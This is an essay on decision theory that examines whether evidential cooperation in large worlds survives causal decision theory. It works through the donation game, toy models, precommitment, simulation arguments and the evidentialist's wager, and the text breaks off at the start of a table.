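# Does evidential cooperation in large worlds collapse under causal decision theory?

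## What evidential cooperation claims, and why causal decision theory gives it no weight

Evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL) is the proposal that you should promote the values of distant agents you can never affect, because doing so is evidence that similar agents will promote yours. Oesterheld (2017) introduced the idea as multiverse-wide superrationality (MSR) in *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making*. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research organisation, uses the newer name, ECL, in its *Overview*, a list of work on the subject that includes some of its own.

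Cooperators hope for a gain from trade. Oesterheld imagines someone who cares only about reducing suffering and lives where hardly any remains. This person can add 1 unit of value by their own lights, or 100 units for agents elsewhere who also want art, science or happy societies. Far away, an art lover lives in a world with plenty of art and a great deal of misery that she could relieve. Each could help the other a lot while giving up little. They cannot communicate, so they cannot make a deal. But if they reason alike, each can take their own decision as evidence of what the other decides, and Treutlein (2023), in *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, therefore describes gains from trade for all.

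Whether such evidence is a reason to act depends on which decision theory is right. According to evidential decision theory (EDT), you should choose the act with the best expected outcome given that you perform it, so the evidence counts. Under causal decision theory (CDT), you should choose the act that can be expected to cause the best outcome. The evidence then has no weight, because your choice causes nothing in the places where the return would have to come from.

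### Two formulas for expected value

Under both theories, you multiply the value of each possible outcome by a probability, add up the results and pick the act with the highest total. The theories differ in which probability you use. In what follows, A is an act, O is an outcome and u(O) is the value of that outcome.

EDT: V(A) = sum over outcomes of P(O given A) × u(O)

CDT: U(A) = sum over outcomes of P(if A were done, O would follow) × u(O)

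The two probabilities usually agree. Studying, for example, makes passing an exam more likely on either reading. They differ when an act is evidence of something it does not cause. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* gives the example of tossing a coin of unknown bias. If it lands heads, that is evidence that the next toss will too, though the first toss does not affect the second. Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, writes the EDT quantity as E(U | A = a), the average utility among agents who in fact do a, and the CDT quantity as E(U(a)), the average utility if an outside intervention set everyone's act to a. Sjölander also notes that decades of debate have produced no consensus on which one a rational agent should maximise.

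### The donation game

The case that divides the theories most clearly comes from the writer and cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter. In Oesterheld's simplified version, 20 people receive the same letter and must answer C or D without talking to one another. Answering C raises every other player's payoff by $2, while answering D raises the player's own payoff by $5. Each player cares only about their own bank balance and knows that all 20 think in similar ways about odd problems like this one.

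If everyone answers C, each player gets 19 × $2 = $38. If everyone answers D, each gets $5. A lone defector gets $43, and a lone cooperator gets nothing.

Suppose n of the other players answer C. You get 2n dollars if you answer C and 2n + 5 dollars if you answer D. Your answer does not cause theirs, so n is the same in both cases, and by CDT's formula D is better by $5. A causal decision theorist would answer D even if the other 19 players were atom-by-atom copies of you, sure to answer as you do.

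Under EDT, you don't hold n fixed. You compare the number of cooperators you expect given that you answer C with the number you expect given that you answer D. C is better if the first number exceeds the second by more than 2.5, which means the probability that each of the other 19 cooperates must be a little over 13 percentage points higher given C than given D. With perfect copies the difference is 100 points, so you compare $38 for C with $5 for D.

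When Hofstadter tried a game of this kind on friends and colleagues, fourteen defected and six cooperated. One of the defectors, Sidney Nagel, wanted to cooperate but raised what is essentially the causal objection to ECL. He could not find a justification for cooperating, because "what I do isn't going to affect what anybody else does."

EDT does not always favour C, however. Oesterheld adds a postal worker who reads the players' cards and tells you, with near-perfect reliability, that 18 of the other 19 will defect. Your own answer is then almost no further evidence about theirs, so the evidential case for C disappears (unless, as Oesterheld argues, you should act on a policy you would have chosen before hearing the news). The proposal concerns distant agents partly because you usually have plenty of better evidence about the people around you than your own behaviour.

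### From twenty players to a large world

ECL also relies on a physical premise, that the world is large enough to contain a great many agents outside your causal reach. The explainer *Cooperating with aliens and AGIs* (Chi Nguyen and Aldred, 2024) lists three ways this could be true, any one of which would be enough. Space may be infinite. Our universe may be one bubble among many, as the cosmological theory of eternal inflation implies. Or quantum events may keep splitting the world into branches, as in the Everett interpretation of quantum mechanics.

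Some of those agents will be correlated agents, meaning agents whose decisions are evidence about one another because they reason alike. Oesterheld builds a deliberately idealised model of them. There are n agents, and their decisions are perfectly correlated: either all help or none does. Their goals do not interfere, so that a benefit to one is neutral for the rest. Each faces the same choice:

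- produce b_u units of value for their own goals, or
- produce b_other units for each of k agents drawn at random from the n.

If you serve yourself, so does everyone, and your goals receive b_u. If you help, so does everyone. Each of the n helpers then has a k/n chance of picking you, and your goals receive n × (k/n) × b_other in expectation, which is k × b_other. Helping is therefore better whenever

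k × b_other > b_u.

The result no longer depends on the size of the world or gives your own values any priority. With k = 1, you should help with a stranger's goals whenever you can serve them even slightly more efficiently than your own.

When CDT evaluates the same choice, it treats the number of other agents who help as unaffected by what you do. The benefit you receive from them is therefore the same whether or not you help, and it cancels out of the comparison. Serving yourself is then worth b_u, while helping is worth (k/n) × b_other, which comes from the chance that your own random draw picks you. That value is exactly zero if you are excluded from the draw, and if you are included, it approaches zero as the number of agents grows. CDT therefore favors serving yourself whenever doing so brings any real benefit to your own values. The evidential return from helping is n times the causal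 return, and ECL's case for helping rests entirely on that factor of n.

Perfect correlation is not essential to the contrast. For two agents who are only partly alike, Oesterheld derives the EDT condition

b_other > b_u / (P(C|C) − P(C|D)),

where P(C|C) is the probability that the other agent cooperates given that you do, and P(C|D) the probability that they cooperate given that you defect. If each is 80 percent likely to do what the other does, the difference is 0.6, and the favour must be worth at least five thirds of its cost. As the correlation weakens the bar rises, but some favour is always large enough to clear it. Under CDT both conditional probabilities give way to one and the same number, the probability that the other agent cooperates anyway. The difference becomes zero, and no favour is large enough.

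The objection can now be put exactly.

1. ECL's reason for helping distant values is that, given that you help, more agents elsewhere can be expected to help yours.
2. Your helping does not cause any of them to help.
3. If CDT is true, only what an act would bring about counts for or against it.
4. So if CDT is true, ECL's reason for helping counts for nothing.

A causal decision theorist can make this argument while granting nearly everything else, including that the world is vast, that it contains agents who reason as you do, and even that your cooperation is excellent evidence of theirs. The dispute is over what to do with that evidence, and an experiment could not settle it. Suppose you cooperate with an exact copy of yourself and end up richer. As Oesterheld concedes, causal decision theorists will answer that the copy would have cooperated anyway and that you would have done even better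 by defecting.

### The toy model, line by line

Chi and Aldred offer a less symmetric model with specific numbers that shows how much of the case for cooperating is causal. Of the model's 1,000,000 agents, 10,000 (including you) share your values exactly, and the other 990,000 have values that are neutral from your point of view. Each agent either defects, producing $1 worth of what they value, or cooperates, producing $3 worth of value spread evenly over all million agents, including themselves.

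The model also needs a figure for acausal influence, Chi and Aldred's term for the way your choice makes a similar choice by a correlated agent more probable without causing it. They set it at 0.002 for each agent who shares your values and 0.001 for each agent who doesn't.

If you defect, you produce $1 directly. Your choice also adds 0.002 to the probability that each of the 9,999 others with your values defects, so you can expect about 20 more of them to produce $1 each for the values you share. You are neutral about what the remaining agents produce for themselves.

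If you cooperate, one hundredth of your $3 reaches agents with your values, so your own act is worth 3 cents to those values. About 20 more agents with your values also cooperate than otherwise would, and each contributes another 3 cents. Most of the gain comes from the other 990,000 agents. Each is 0.001 more likely to cooperate given that you do, so about 990 more of them cooperate, and at 3 cents each they contribute $29.70.

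| Source of the value | If you defect | If you cooperate |
|---|---|---|
| Your own act | $1.00 | $0.03 |
| Other agents with your values | about $20.00 | about $0.60 |
| Agents with other values | $0 | $29.70 |
| Total | about $21 | about $30 |

An evidential decision theorist compares the totals and cooperates. A causal decision theorist can use only the first row, where cooperating means giving up a dollar to get back 3 cents.

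Enlarging the world does not strengthen the causal case for cooperating. With a billion agents in the same proportions, the totals grow to about $20,000 for defecting and $30,300 for cooperating, but the first row stays at $1 for defecting and 3 cents for cooperating. Chi and Aldred do mention one way cooperation can win causally within the model: enough agents share your values. With these payoffs, that means more than a third of the population, since the $3 then returns more than $1 to your own side. Cooperation wins in that case through ordinary efficiency, which doesn't require any correlation.

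The evidential verdict is less secure than it appears from the totals, because it depends mostly on the ratio between the two influence figures. If the 0.001 were below about 0.0007, defecting would win on EDT too. Chi and Aldred call the size of this ratio highly contested, and DiGiovanni (2025) argues in *Why Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds might not be action-guiding* that agents may well be much more correlated with those who share their values than with those who do not. If so, ECL could fail to guide action even for people who reject CDT. That difficulty is separate, and more favourable figures could remove it, whereas no choice of influence figures changes the first row.

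### A conditional proposal

ECL's proponents acknowledge this. Oesterheld writes near the start of the 2017 paper that superrationality is an application of non-causal decision theories, which can give weight to links between decisions other than causal ones. The paper takes no side among these theories, which include EDT and functional decision theory. According to the explainer's companion FAQ, *Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds* (2024), what matters in functional decision theory is a logical connection between your choice and the other agent's. Oesterheld finds the arguments against CDT much more convincing than those for it, but states in an appendix that the paper has assumed throughout that some acausal theory is correct, then asks what might be left for readers who disagree.

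Later writers still state this condition. Chi and Aldred's summary begins "According to non-causal decision theories", and DiGiovanni defines ECL as what follows if you endorse an acausal theory. So the causal objection denies an explicit premise of the argument rather than exposing a hidden flaw in it. Whether the objection matters depends on how likely the premise is, and on what to do if you are unsure of it.

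### CDT being true and CDT being common

The objection is different from the worry that most agents may be causal decision theorists and so will not cooperate. There is some reason to expect this. Oesterheld cites a survey of professional philosophers in which about 30 percent gave CDT's answer to Newcomb's problem, the standard test case in the field, and only about 20 percent gave the opposite answer. And if you cooperate for superrational reasons, your choice is no evidence of what agents who do not accept such reasons will do.

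But this worry is about the number of partners, and a large world can contain enough of them even if most agents are not correlated with you. Oesterheld supposes that 99.99 percent of all agents have no correlation with you here. If the rest number only a billion, and your cooperating makes each of them 1 percent more likely to cooperate, you can still expect 10 million more cooperators. Many of the agents you help will be free riders. You may leave them out where you can identify them, since this rule doesn't hurt other cooperators. Where you can't, cooperating can still be worthwhile despite the resources spent on them.

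The toy model supports this. Suppose nine in ten of its agents, in both groups, are causal decision theorists whose choices are unrelated to yours, and they still receive their share of every $3. The values in the acausal rows shrink to a tenth. Defecting is now worth about $3.00 and cooperating about $3.06, so EDT still narrowly favors cooperating. In the world of a billion agents, one correlated agent in a thousand is enough to restore the original $21 and $30.

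If CDT is true, by contrast, even a billion cooperators highly correlated with you would not give you the kind of reason to cooperate that ECL appeals to, because your choice would not affect whether they helped you.

The two claims are not fully independent, though. Chi and Aldred expect distant agents to resemble us partly because capable reasoners should converge on the one objectively correct way to reason, if there is one. If that way is CDT, the same convergence would also reduce the number of cooperators.

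## What a causal decision theorist can still accept

A causal decision theorist can behave much as an evidential one would if some available act causes the cooperation that ECL treats only as likely. That act might occur before the cooperators separate, in a universe that keeps splitting, or inside someone else's simulation. The usual account of what a choice causes might also be too narrow.

### Binding yourself before the copying

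Oesterheld imagines a visit from Omega, a perfect predictor you can trust completely. Tomorrow you will play the donation game for a thousand times the usual payouts. Tonight Omega will copy you atom by atom, and the copies will be the other 19 players. Omega leaves you a book on how to use self-hypnosis to commit yourself to any action.

Suppose you accept CDT and care only about your own money. If you do nothing today, tomorrow all 20 of you will answer D, as in the ordinary game, and receive $5,000 each. But the copies don't exist yet, and all of them will come from the person who goes to bed tonight. If you hypnotise yourself today into answering C, you cause all 20 of you to answer C, and you receive 19 × $2,000 = $38,000. So under CDT you should hypnotise yourself, because the number of other cooperators, which CDT holds fixed in the ordinary game, now depends on what you do.

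You would not have come to accept superrationality. If the players could tell who was the original, you would do better to commit to answering C if you are a copy and D if you are the original, which would earn you $43,000.

Instead of preparing for each such game separately, you could adopt a general rule at some time t: in any later situation, do what you would have committed yourself to at t. Counterfactual mugging, another of Oesterheld's examples, shows the limit of this rule for a causal decision theorist. Omega tosses a fair coin. On tails, it asks you for $100. On heads, it pays you $10,000 if it predicts that you would have paid on tails. If a commitment to pay can affect the prediction, making it before the toss is worth 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950. But a causal decision theorist will make it only if Omega bases the prediction on a future version of them. If Omega uses a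 model of you that it made last year, nothing you do now can change the prediction, and committing only risks losing $100.

For the same reason, you cannot influence ECL's distant partners. They resemble you because they evolved in similar conditions or reason in similar ways, not because anyone copied them from you. Their decisions will not result from yours, whether they already exist or will be born in a billion years.

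Making the commitment earlier would not help either. *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) discusses a predictor who relies on your genes. Any commitment you make after birth is too late to affect the prediction, though you could imagine choosing your genes before birth. Even that imagined choice would not help with a distant agent, because your genes have no effect on what happens there. Oesterheld accepts that precommitment does not give causal decision theorists full ECL, but he sees one partial exception.

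### Later branches of yourself

If the Everett interpretation is right, the universe constantly produces enormous numbers of near-copies of you, without any need for Omega. All the later branches develop from your present state, so a commitment you make now can cause cooperation in all of them. Oesterheld concludes that a "weaker version" of the case for ECL still applies to causal decision theorists.

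This argument requires a large world in which your copies descend from you, as they would under the Everett interpretation of quantum mechanics. An exact duplicate of you far away in infinite space would not qualify, because it does not descend from you. Oesterheld cites tentative polls that put support for the Everett interpretation among physicists at between 10 and 50 percent.

A more serious problem is that the branches may have little to trade. When answering a different objection, Oesterheld remarks that near-copies of you would probably share most of your values, so you wouldn't need to cooperate with them, although you might need to coordinate. In Treutlein's model, trade is impossible if the players are certain they all have the same values and circumstances. Together these points suggest, though neither paper draws this conclusion, that an Everettian commitment gains you little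 unless your values drift apart between branches.

Binding your later branches to cooperate benefits your present values only if enough of those branches drift. Suppose, for illustration, that one branch in 100 comes to have different values. Each branch can produce 1 unit for its own values or 100 units for the other side's, as in the example of the suffering reducer and the art lover. If you now bind every branch to help the other side, your present values lose 99 units, one from each branch that kept them, and gain 100 units from the branch that did not, for a net gain of 1 unit. If only one branch in 200 drifts, they lose 199 units and gain 100.

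Someone who can bind their later selves can also do better by making every branch serve their *present* values. In the first case, this gains the 100 units and loses nothing. But it protects their values from change and involves no trade with anyone.

A real compromise makes more sense if you expect to revise your values for good reasons, and want whatever you come to care about to do well in every branch. You could then have a causal reason to make your future selves help one another. This would still benefit only people you might become. Branches that separated from yours long ago, including those where evolution went differently, probably contain far more varied values, but your commitment comes too late to affect them.

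### The chance that you are a simulation

In Newcomb's problem, a predictor has put $1,000 in a transparent box and either $1,000,000 or nothing in an opaque one. You can take the opaque box alone or take both. The opaque box contains the million only if the predictor expected you to take it alone. Causal decision theorists usually take both boxes, since their choice cannot change what is inside.

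But if the predictor works by simulating you, and the simulation cannot tell that it is one, you might be the simulation. Oesterheld notes that CDT may then favour taking one box, provided the simulated version still cares about the money paid to the real one. Cooper and colleagues calculate the expected gain for someone who thinks the two possibilities equally likely. If you are the simulation, taking one box causes the predictor to put in the million. If you are the real person, it costs you $1,000. The expected gain from taking one box is therefore 0.5 × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $1,000 = $499,500.

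For this to work for ECL, a distant agent would have to simulate you and promote your values only if the simulation chose to promote hers. If you are that simulation, your choice causally affects what she does, because you are running inside her world. You would also need to care about the same things whether or not you were simulated. An altruist meets this condition more easily than someone who wants money, because a person who wants less suffering everywhere can want that inside a simulation too.

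Even a small probability of being the simulation can be enough. Suppose again that helping sets your values back by 1 unit if you are the original, and advances them by 100 units if you are the art lover's simulation. CDT then favours helping if the probability that you are the simulation exceeds 1 in 101. But you have no reason to think that such simulations are even that common among the situations you might be in.

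Treutlein describes acausal trade as agents using mutual simulations to reach an agreement, and finds important parallels between it and ECL. They are still different kinds of cooperation, because in acausal trade your partner finds out what you would do and responds to it. ECL relies on the two of you reasoning alike, so neither has to find out what the other would do.

The difference affects whom you should help. Oesterheld argues that under ECL you should help even cooperators who can never benefit you, because doing so is evidence that others who *can* benefit you will help. For a causal decision theorist, the possibility of being simulated supports helping only where a simulator will respond to the result, and most of the correlated agents ECL relies on need not be simulating anyone.

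### Treating another agent's choice as possibly your own

Cooper and colleagues then ask whether the same reasoning can work without literal simulations. If another agent's choice depends on yours, perhaps you should be unsure which of the two choices you are making. They look for beliefs of this kind under which CDT allows the *ex ante* optimal policy, the one with the best expected outcome when you judge it in advance and count all the evidence it gives about other agents.

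Their method can be tried on the two partly similar agents from earlier, each 80 percent likely to do what the other does. You give probability one half to being yourself, in which case helping costs your values b_u. You give the other half to being in the other agent's position. There, choosing to help raises the probability that this agent helps from 0.2 to 0.8, which is worth 0.6 × b_other to your values. CDT now favours helping whenever

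0.6 × b_other > b_u.

This is the same condition that follows from EDT. More generally, Cooper and colleagues prove that CDT can be compatible with the *ex ante* optimal policy whenever the other agents' behaviour depends smoothly enough on yours.

However, this version of CDT permits the best policy without requiring it. A policy passes if you would have no causal reason to depart from it when you expect to follow it, and bad policies can pass too. One of the paper's examples is a prisoner's dilemma between Dorothea and her twin Theodora, who decides twice and forgets the first occasion. Theodora's choices resemble Dorothea's imperfectly, as if on each occasion she ran three simulations of her sister and usually followed the majority. Dorothea should then think it six times as likely that she is one of the six simulations as that she is the real Dorothea. Three policies pass: cooperating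 with a probability of about 0.88, which is the best policy available to her; always defecting; and cooperating with a probability of about 0.36, which is the worst policy of all.

The proofs also assume that the agents randomise independently each time they choose, and that the other agents' behaviour varies continuously with yours, so that a tiny change in your policy never produces a sudden jump in theirs. Many of the results also require it to vary differentiably. Without continuity, there are problems where the best policy fails under any theory of self-location that meets two modest conditions: you take seriously the possibility of being an exact copy of yourself, if such a copy may exist, and you give no credence to being in a situation that is certain not to arise.

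The beliefs ECL requires are a bigger obstacle than the mathematics. You would have to think that you may be making the choice of a distant agent with a different body, surroundings and values, and still choose to serve your own values. Cooper and colleagues point out that the approach can fail even for twins with differently coloured shoes, if each twin considers only the possibility of being someone who sees what she sees. So if a causal decision theorist looks around and concludes that she is on Earth, this argument gives her no reason to cooperate.

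### Spohn's revised causal theory

On the simulation approach, your choice affects either your own act or the other agent's, but never both. In *Reversing 30 years of discussion* (2012), the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn proposes a version of CDT in which a single decision can affect both. He separates the act from the decision that produces it, and takes the decision to consist of the beliefs and desires that lead to an intention.

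A puzzle about a toxin shows the separation most clearly. A scientist will pay you $10,000 if a brain scanner detects, by midnight, that you intend to drink a toxin at noon tomorrow. The toxin will make you ill for a few hours, and you keep the money whether or not you drink it. At noon you will have nothing to gain by drinking, so it seems that you can't intend to. Spohn replies that you can decide before midnight, once and for all. This decision causes both the scanner's reading and tomorrow's drinking, and the reward outweighs the illness.

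Spohn treats Newcomb's problem in the same way. If you have long been committed to taking one box, that commitment can cause both the prediction and your act, so a causal decision theorist should have that commitment. He admits that it sounds strange to say you were committed all along to something you had never thought about, and that this may be the weak part of his account.

Spohn still denies that purely evidential links matter in general. He thinks a link between your act and an outcome matters only when your decision is their common cause. Suppose a gene causes both lung cancer and the desire to smoke, while smoking itself is harmless. You may as well smoke, because abstaining would not remove the gene. If the desire itself caused the cancer, you should not have the desire, and so should not smoke.

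This restriction is a problem for ECL. Spohn's *Dependency Equilibria and the Causal Structure of Decision and Game Situations* defends cooperation in a one-off prisoner's dilemma by describing the two players' decisions as causally entangled. Each decision extends over enough time for the decisions to influence each other. Without this link, Spohn writes, joint defection would be the only rational solution. Agents who are permanently out of causal contact cannot have this link. If they reason alike because similar conditions shaped them both, their situation is closer to that of the smoker with the gene.

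It is therefore doubtful that Spohn's theory supports ECL, although Treutlein lists it, along with one by Roland Poellinger, among variants of CDT that can recommend cooperating with a sufficiently similar agent. Treutlein's reading has some support, since Spohn says that players should see their decisions as entangled even when they cannot communicate. But two prisoners who cannot talk may still have influenced each other in the past, whereas agents in causally disconnected regions never have.

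Other revisions go further, such as a family of theories that Cooper and colleagues describe. In these theories, you choose a logical fact, namely what an agent like you decides, and this fact influences what happens wherever such an agent decides. Your choice could therefore influence ECL's distant partners. A theory of this kind would reject the objection's second premise, that your helping does not cause any of them to help, by using a sense of "cause" that needs no physical connection. The objection still holds for any theory, including standard CDT, that requires an ordinary causal path from your decision to theirs.

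## Hedging between decision theories: the evidentialist's wager

If you are certain of CDT, you can ignore ECL's evidential benefits. If you are only fairly confident, you have to consider the chance that CDT is wrong, which may matter in a large world even if it is small.

### How confident you can be in CDT

Somewhat more philosophers side with CDT on Newcomb's problem than against it. The 30 and 20 percent that Oesterheld cites come from the 2009 PhilPapers survey of 931 philosophers. Bourget and Chalmers (2023), in *Philosophers on Philosophy*, report on a larger survey from 2020, in which 39.0 percent accepted or leaned towards taking both boxes, 31.2 percent favoured one, and 30.2 percent gave some other answer. The higher figures don't show that opinion has moved, because the 2020 survey covered a broader population, made it easier to endorse several answers, and left out of its percentages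 anyone who skipped the question or didn't know the problem well enough.

Specialists favour CDT more strongly. In the breakdown by field in *2020 PhilPapers Survey Results*, 73 percent of 48 decision theorists would take both boxes and 21 percent would take one. These answers are only a rough guide to support for the theories, since Spohn, for instance, takes one box on causal grounds. The share of specialists who hold a view also isn't the probability that it is true. Still, you need an unusually good argument to be 99 percent sure of an answer that a fifth of specialists reject.

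The best-known argument against CDT is that people who take one box tend to leave richer. *When to take one box, when to take two* (2026) gives the standard EDT calculation for a predictor who is right with probability R. One box is worth R × $1,000,000 on average, and both are worth $1,000 + (1 − R) × $1,000,000, so one box is worth more whenever R exceeds 50.05 percent. Causal decision theorists reply that people who take both boxes get as much as they could have, because the million was never available to them.

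### A seller who profits from CDT

In *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists*, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021) look for a case where that reply is less convincing, because the causal decision theorist could refuse the offer without losing anything but accepts it. In their Adversarial Offer, a seller has two boxes at $1 each, and you may buy one or neither. Yesterday she predicted what you would do and put $3 in each box she expected you *not* to buy. You both know her predictions are right 75 percent of the time.

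Whichever box you buy, there is a 25 percent chance that it contains the $3. You pay $1 for a box worth 75 cents on average, so your expected loss is 25 cents. Under EDT, you buy nothing.

Under CDT, you buy a box. Let p0, p1 and p2 be your probabilities, before you choose, that the seller predicted no purchase, the first box or the second box. The first box contains money with probability p0 + p2, and the second with probability p0 + p1. These add up to 1 + p0, so at least one box has a 50% or better chance of containing $3. Your choice can't change what is inside, so CDT values that box at $1.50 or more, and buying it has an expected gain of at least 50 cents. Once you have paid, you will realise that the seller probably predicted your choice and left the box empty.

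Oesterheld and Conitzer then turn the expected loss into a certain one. The seller makes her prediction on Sunday and will offer you the boxes on Tuesday. On Monday, she offers to cancel the sale for 20 cents. You can't bind yourself on Monday to refuse the boxes, and you know that on Tuesday you will follow CDT, buy one and lose 25 cents on average. So under CDT you should pay the 20 cents, although you could have refused both offers and lost nothing.

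The seller doesn't need to be especially good at predicting you. If she is right 55 percent of the time, she can put $2.10 in the boxes instead of $3. You will still think one of them is worth at least $1.05, but the one you buy will be worth about 95 cents on average.

In *More troublesome sequential choices*, Wolfgang Schwarz replies that this calculation uses the wrong probabilities. On the version of CDT he prefers, an option has to look best at the moment you choose it, not before you start deliberating. As you lean towards the first box, you become more confident that it is empty, and the second looks better. Leaning towards the second has the opposite effect. If you lean towards buying nothing, both boxes probably contain $3. You should therefore remain undecided, and if the seller can't foresee how your indecision will end, you will make a profit on average and have no reason to pay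 on Monday.

This is a good answer to a seller who can't predict the outcome of your indecision. If she can predict it, Schwarz accepts that you have no stable choice. He finds it intuitive that buying nothing is better than buying a box, but he could understand someone who thought that rationality doesn't settle the matter. Oesterheld and Conitzer describe a related difficulty, in which the seller leaves both boxes empty whenever she expects you to randomise. In that case, no option still looks best once you know you will choose it. So a causal decision theorist can avoid the certain loss, but perhaps only by accepting a theory on which there is sometimes no acceptable option.

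### A prisoner who pays for better news

EDT has problems too. In *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, Isaacs and Levinstein (2024) describe a prisoner, John, whose captors have privately tossed a fair coin. They will free him if it landed heads and torture him if it landed tails. In each of two rounds, a light gives him a clue by flashing green or red. It flashes green with 90 percent probability if the coin landed heads and 10 percent if it landed tails. Whenever John sees red, he may pay $1 to rig the light to flash red in any later round. His captors then erase his memory of the decision. He knows that he will always decide the same way on seeing red, and he now sees red.

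If John doesn't pay, he should be 90 percent confident that the coin landed tails. If he does pay, the light may flash red in both rounds, in which case the second flash adds no evidence and the probability of torture is still 90 percent. Or it may have flashed green in the first round and red in the second, in which case the clues cancel out and the probability is 50 percent. John doesn't know which round he is in, so if he pays, his confidence that he will be tortured is between 50 and 90 percent. Under EDT he should therefore pay, even though paying has no effect on the coin.

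Isaacs and Levinstein acknowledge that the argument depends on a disputed question about how to form beliefs when you don't know where you are in a sequence of events. On one view, paying brings no good news. The case also counts only against EDT. John should keep his dollar under functional decision theory as well as CDT, so someone who finds the example convincing could shift credence from EDT to another non-causal theory rather than to CDT.

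Both sides have serious arguments, and a substantial minority of specialists reject CDT, so it seems reasonable to give non-causal theories at least 10 or 20 percent credence.

### From a footnote to a wager

Oesterheld's 2017 paper deals with this uncertainty in a footnote. Even ardent defenders of CDT, he suggests, may give some probability to its being wrong, and they should then give ECL some weight too. He cites work by the philosopher William MacAskill from 2016 on uncertainty between decision theories, and an argument by Treutlein from 2017 that non-causal theories dominate the resulting expected-value calculations if the universe is large enough. Treutlein (2018), in *Three wagers for multiverse-wide superrationality*, then offered three wagers in favour of the view that ECL should affect what we do. Both Oesterheld and Treutlein were among the co-authors when MacAskill, Vallinder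 and colleagues (2021), in *The Evidentialist's Wager*, set out the argument in full. It has three premises:

1. You should give EDT at least some credence, because well-informed experts disagree about it.
2. If you are an altruist in a large world, the stakes are much higher under EDT than under CDT, because many correlated agents face choices like yours.
3. If you are unsure which theory is right, you should hedge, giving weight to the stakes under each theory as well as to your credence in it.

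If all three are true, you should usually act as EDT recommends, even if you think CDT is much more likely to be right. The same argument works for functional decision theory. The argument requires altruism because someone who wants money only for themselves gains nothing when correlated agents elsewhere do well.

MacAskill and colleagues begin their case for hedging with a choice that matters under only one of the two theories. Box A is empty, and box B contains $1 million if a 99 percent reliable predictor expected you to take B alone. Taking the empty box as well makes no difference under CDT, but under EDT it is worse by $0.98 million. Even if you are 90 percent confident in CDT, it seems clear that you should leave the empty box. But if you ought simply to follow whichever theory is correct, and CDT is correct, you have no reason to leave it.

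MacAskill and colleagues then vary how much is at stake under each theory. In one case, an opaque box may contain a million doses of a cure for a fatal disease, while a transparent box contains a stick of gum. It seems right to leave the gum. In the reverse case, the transparent box contains a million doses, and the opaque box contains a million doses plus a stick of gum if the predictor expected you to take it alone. Here it seems right to take both boxes, because only the gum is at stake under EDT. People appear to think this way. In a study that MacAskill and colleagues ran with other researchers, subjects were more likely to take one box when more was at stake under EDT. This is evidence that people hedge, but you have to trust their intuitions for it to support the claim that they *should*.

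Their other argument is about the value of information. Suppose lives depend on your choice, and for $5 you can buy a book that proves which decision theory is correct. Not buying it would seem reckless. But whichever theory is correct, you would do better by its standards to follow it without buying the book. The book is worth buying only if what you ought to do depends on your uncertainty between the theories.

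MacAskill's earlier work gives a formula for hedging. If V(A) and U(A) are the expected values of an act under EDT and CDT, its meta expected value is

M(A) = P(EDT) × V(A) + P(CDT) × U(A),

where P(EDT) and P(CDT) are your credences in the two theories. You choose the act with the highest total. When the theories disagree, you follow EDT if

P(EDT) × EDT's stakes > P(CDT) × CDT's stakes.

### One scale for both theories

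You can add V and U only if they are in the same units, and moral theories often lack a common unit. Suppose you could save five people by pushing one person off a bridge, and you are torn between a theory on which only consequences matter and one on which the push is forbidden. Neither theory includes a way to weigh the wrongness of the push against the five lives.

MacAskill and colleagues argue that decision theories are much easier to compare than moral theories. The formulas for EDT and CDT differ only in their probabilities. Neither theory determines how valuable an outcome is, so an altruist can take those values from her moral views. Becoming unsure whether to count correlations gives her no reason to change her mind about how good it is to save ten lives.

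Some decision theorists instead derive a person's values from their preferences, so EDT and CDT could in principle produce different value functions. MacAskill and colleagues answer with a theorem by the philosopher James Joyce, which covers both theories and treats preferences as conditional on a supposition. EDT and CDT can differ on what follows if you suppose that you perform a particular act, but they give the same answer if you suppose only something trivially true. Your preferences on that trivial supposition are enough to determine a single value function.

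A shared scale doesn't guarantee that EDT will have the higher stakes. Suppose box A contains $10,000 for an effective charity, and box B contains $20,000 for it if a 99 percent reliable predictor expected you to take B alone. The stakes are $10,000 under CDT and $9,600 under EDT. Now suppose you have an evil twin who always chooses as you do, for amounts half the size of yours, and gives the money to an anti-charity that cancels out your charity's work dollar for dollar. CDT's stakes stay the same, while EDT's fall to $4,800. The wager works only if the choices of correlated agents on balance serve what you value.

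### Moral Newcomb

The paper's main example replaces the money in Newcomb's problem with doses of a cure for a fatal disease, each of which saves one life. The predictor is again 99 percent reliable. Box A contains one dose. Box B contains ten doses if the predictor expected you to take only Box B, and none otherwise.

Under EDT, taking B alone saves 0.99 × 10 = 9.9 lives in expectation, while taking both boxes saves 1 + 0.01 × 10 = 1.1, so the stakes are 8.8 lives. Under CDT, taking both boxes always saves one more life than taking B alone, so the stakes are 1 life.

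If you give EDT a credence of 1 percent, the weighted stakes are 0.01 × 8.8 = 0.088 for EDT and 0.99 × 1 = 0.99 for CDT, so you should take both boxes. EDT's stakes would have to grow by a factor of 0.99 / 0.088 = 11.25 for the two to be equal.

Correlated agents can raise EDT's stakes by that factor. If other people face the same problem, and your taking one box makes each of them 1 percentage point more likely to do so, then each adds one hundredth of 8.8 lives to EDT's stakes. Adding the required 10.25 times the original stakes takes 1,025 people. CDT's stakes stay at one life however many people there are.

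MacAskill and colleagues consider 1,025 a very modest requirement. They cite the philosopher Nick Bostrom's estimate that Earth alone could sustain 10^16 future lives of normal length. If only one in a trillion of those people faced a similar problem and made choices correlated with yours to this degree, there would be 10,000 of them. MacAskill and colleagues expect reasonable people to disagree about the empirical questions of how many such people there really are and how strongly their choices correlate with yours.

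### Hedging in the toy model

The same method can be applied to Chi and Aldred's toy model of a million agents, though the sums that follow are not theirs. The stakes are $9.33 under EDT, the gap between $30.33 for cooperating and $21.00 for defecting, and 97 cents under CDT. Hedging favours cooperating if

P(EDT) × $9.33 > P(CDT) × $0.97.

If these are the only two theories you take seriously, your credence in EDT must be above about 9.4 percent. That is less than half the share of decision theorists who would take one box in Newcomb's problem.

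The threshold varies greatly with the population size and your acausal influence on each agent. The proportion of agents who share your values and the ratio of your influence on them to your influence on everyone else are constant across the table.

| Number of agents | Influence on each | EDT's stakes | CDT's stakes | Credence in EDT needed to cooperate |
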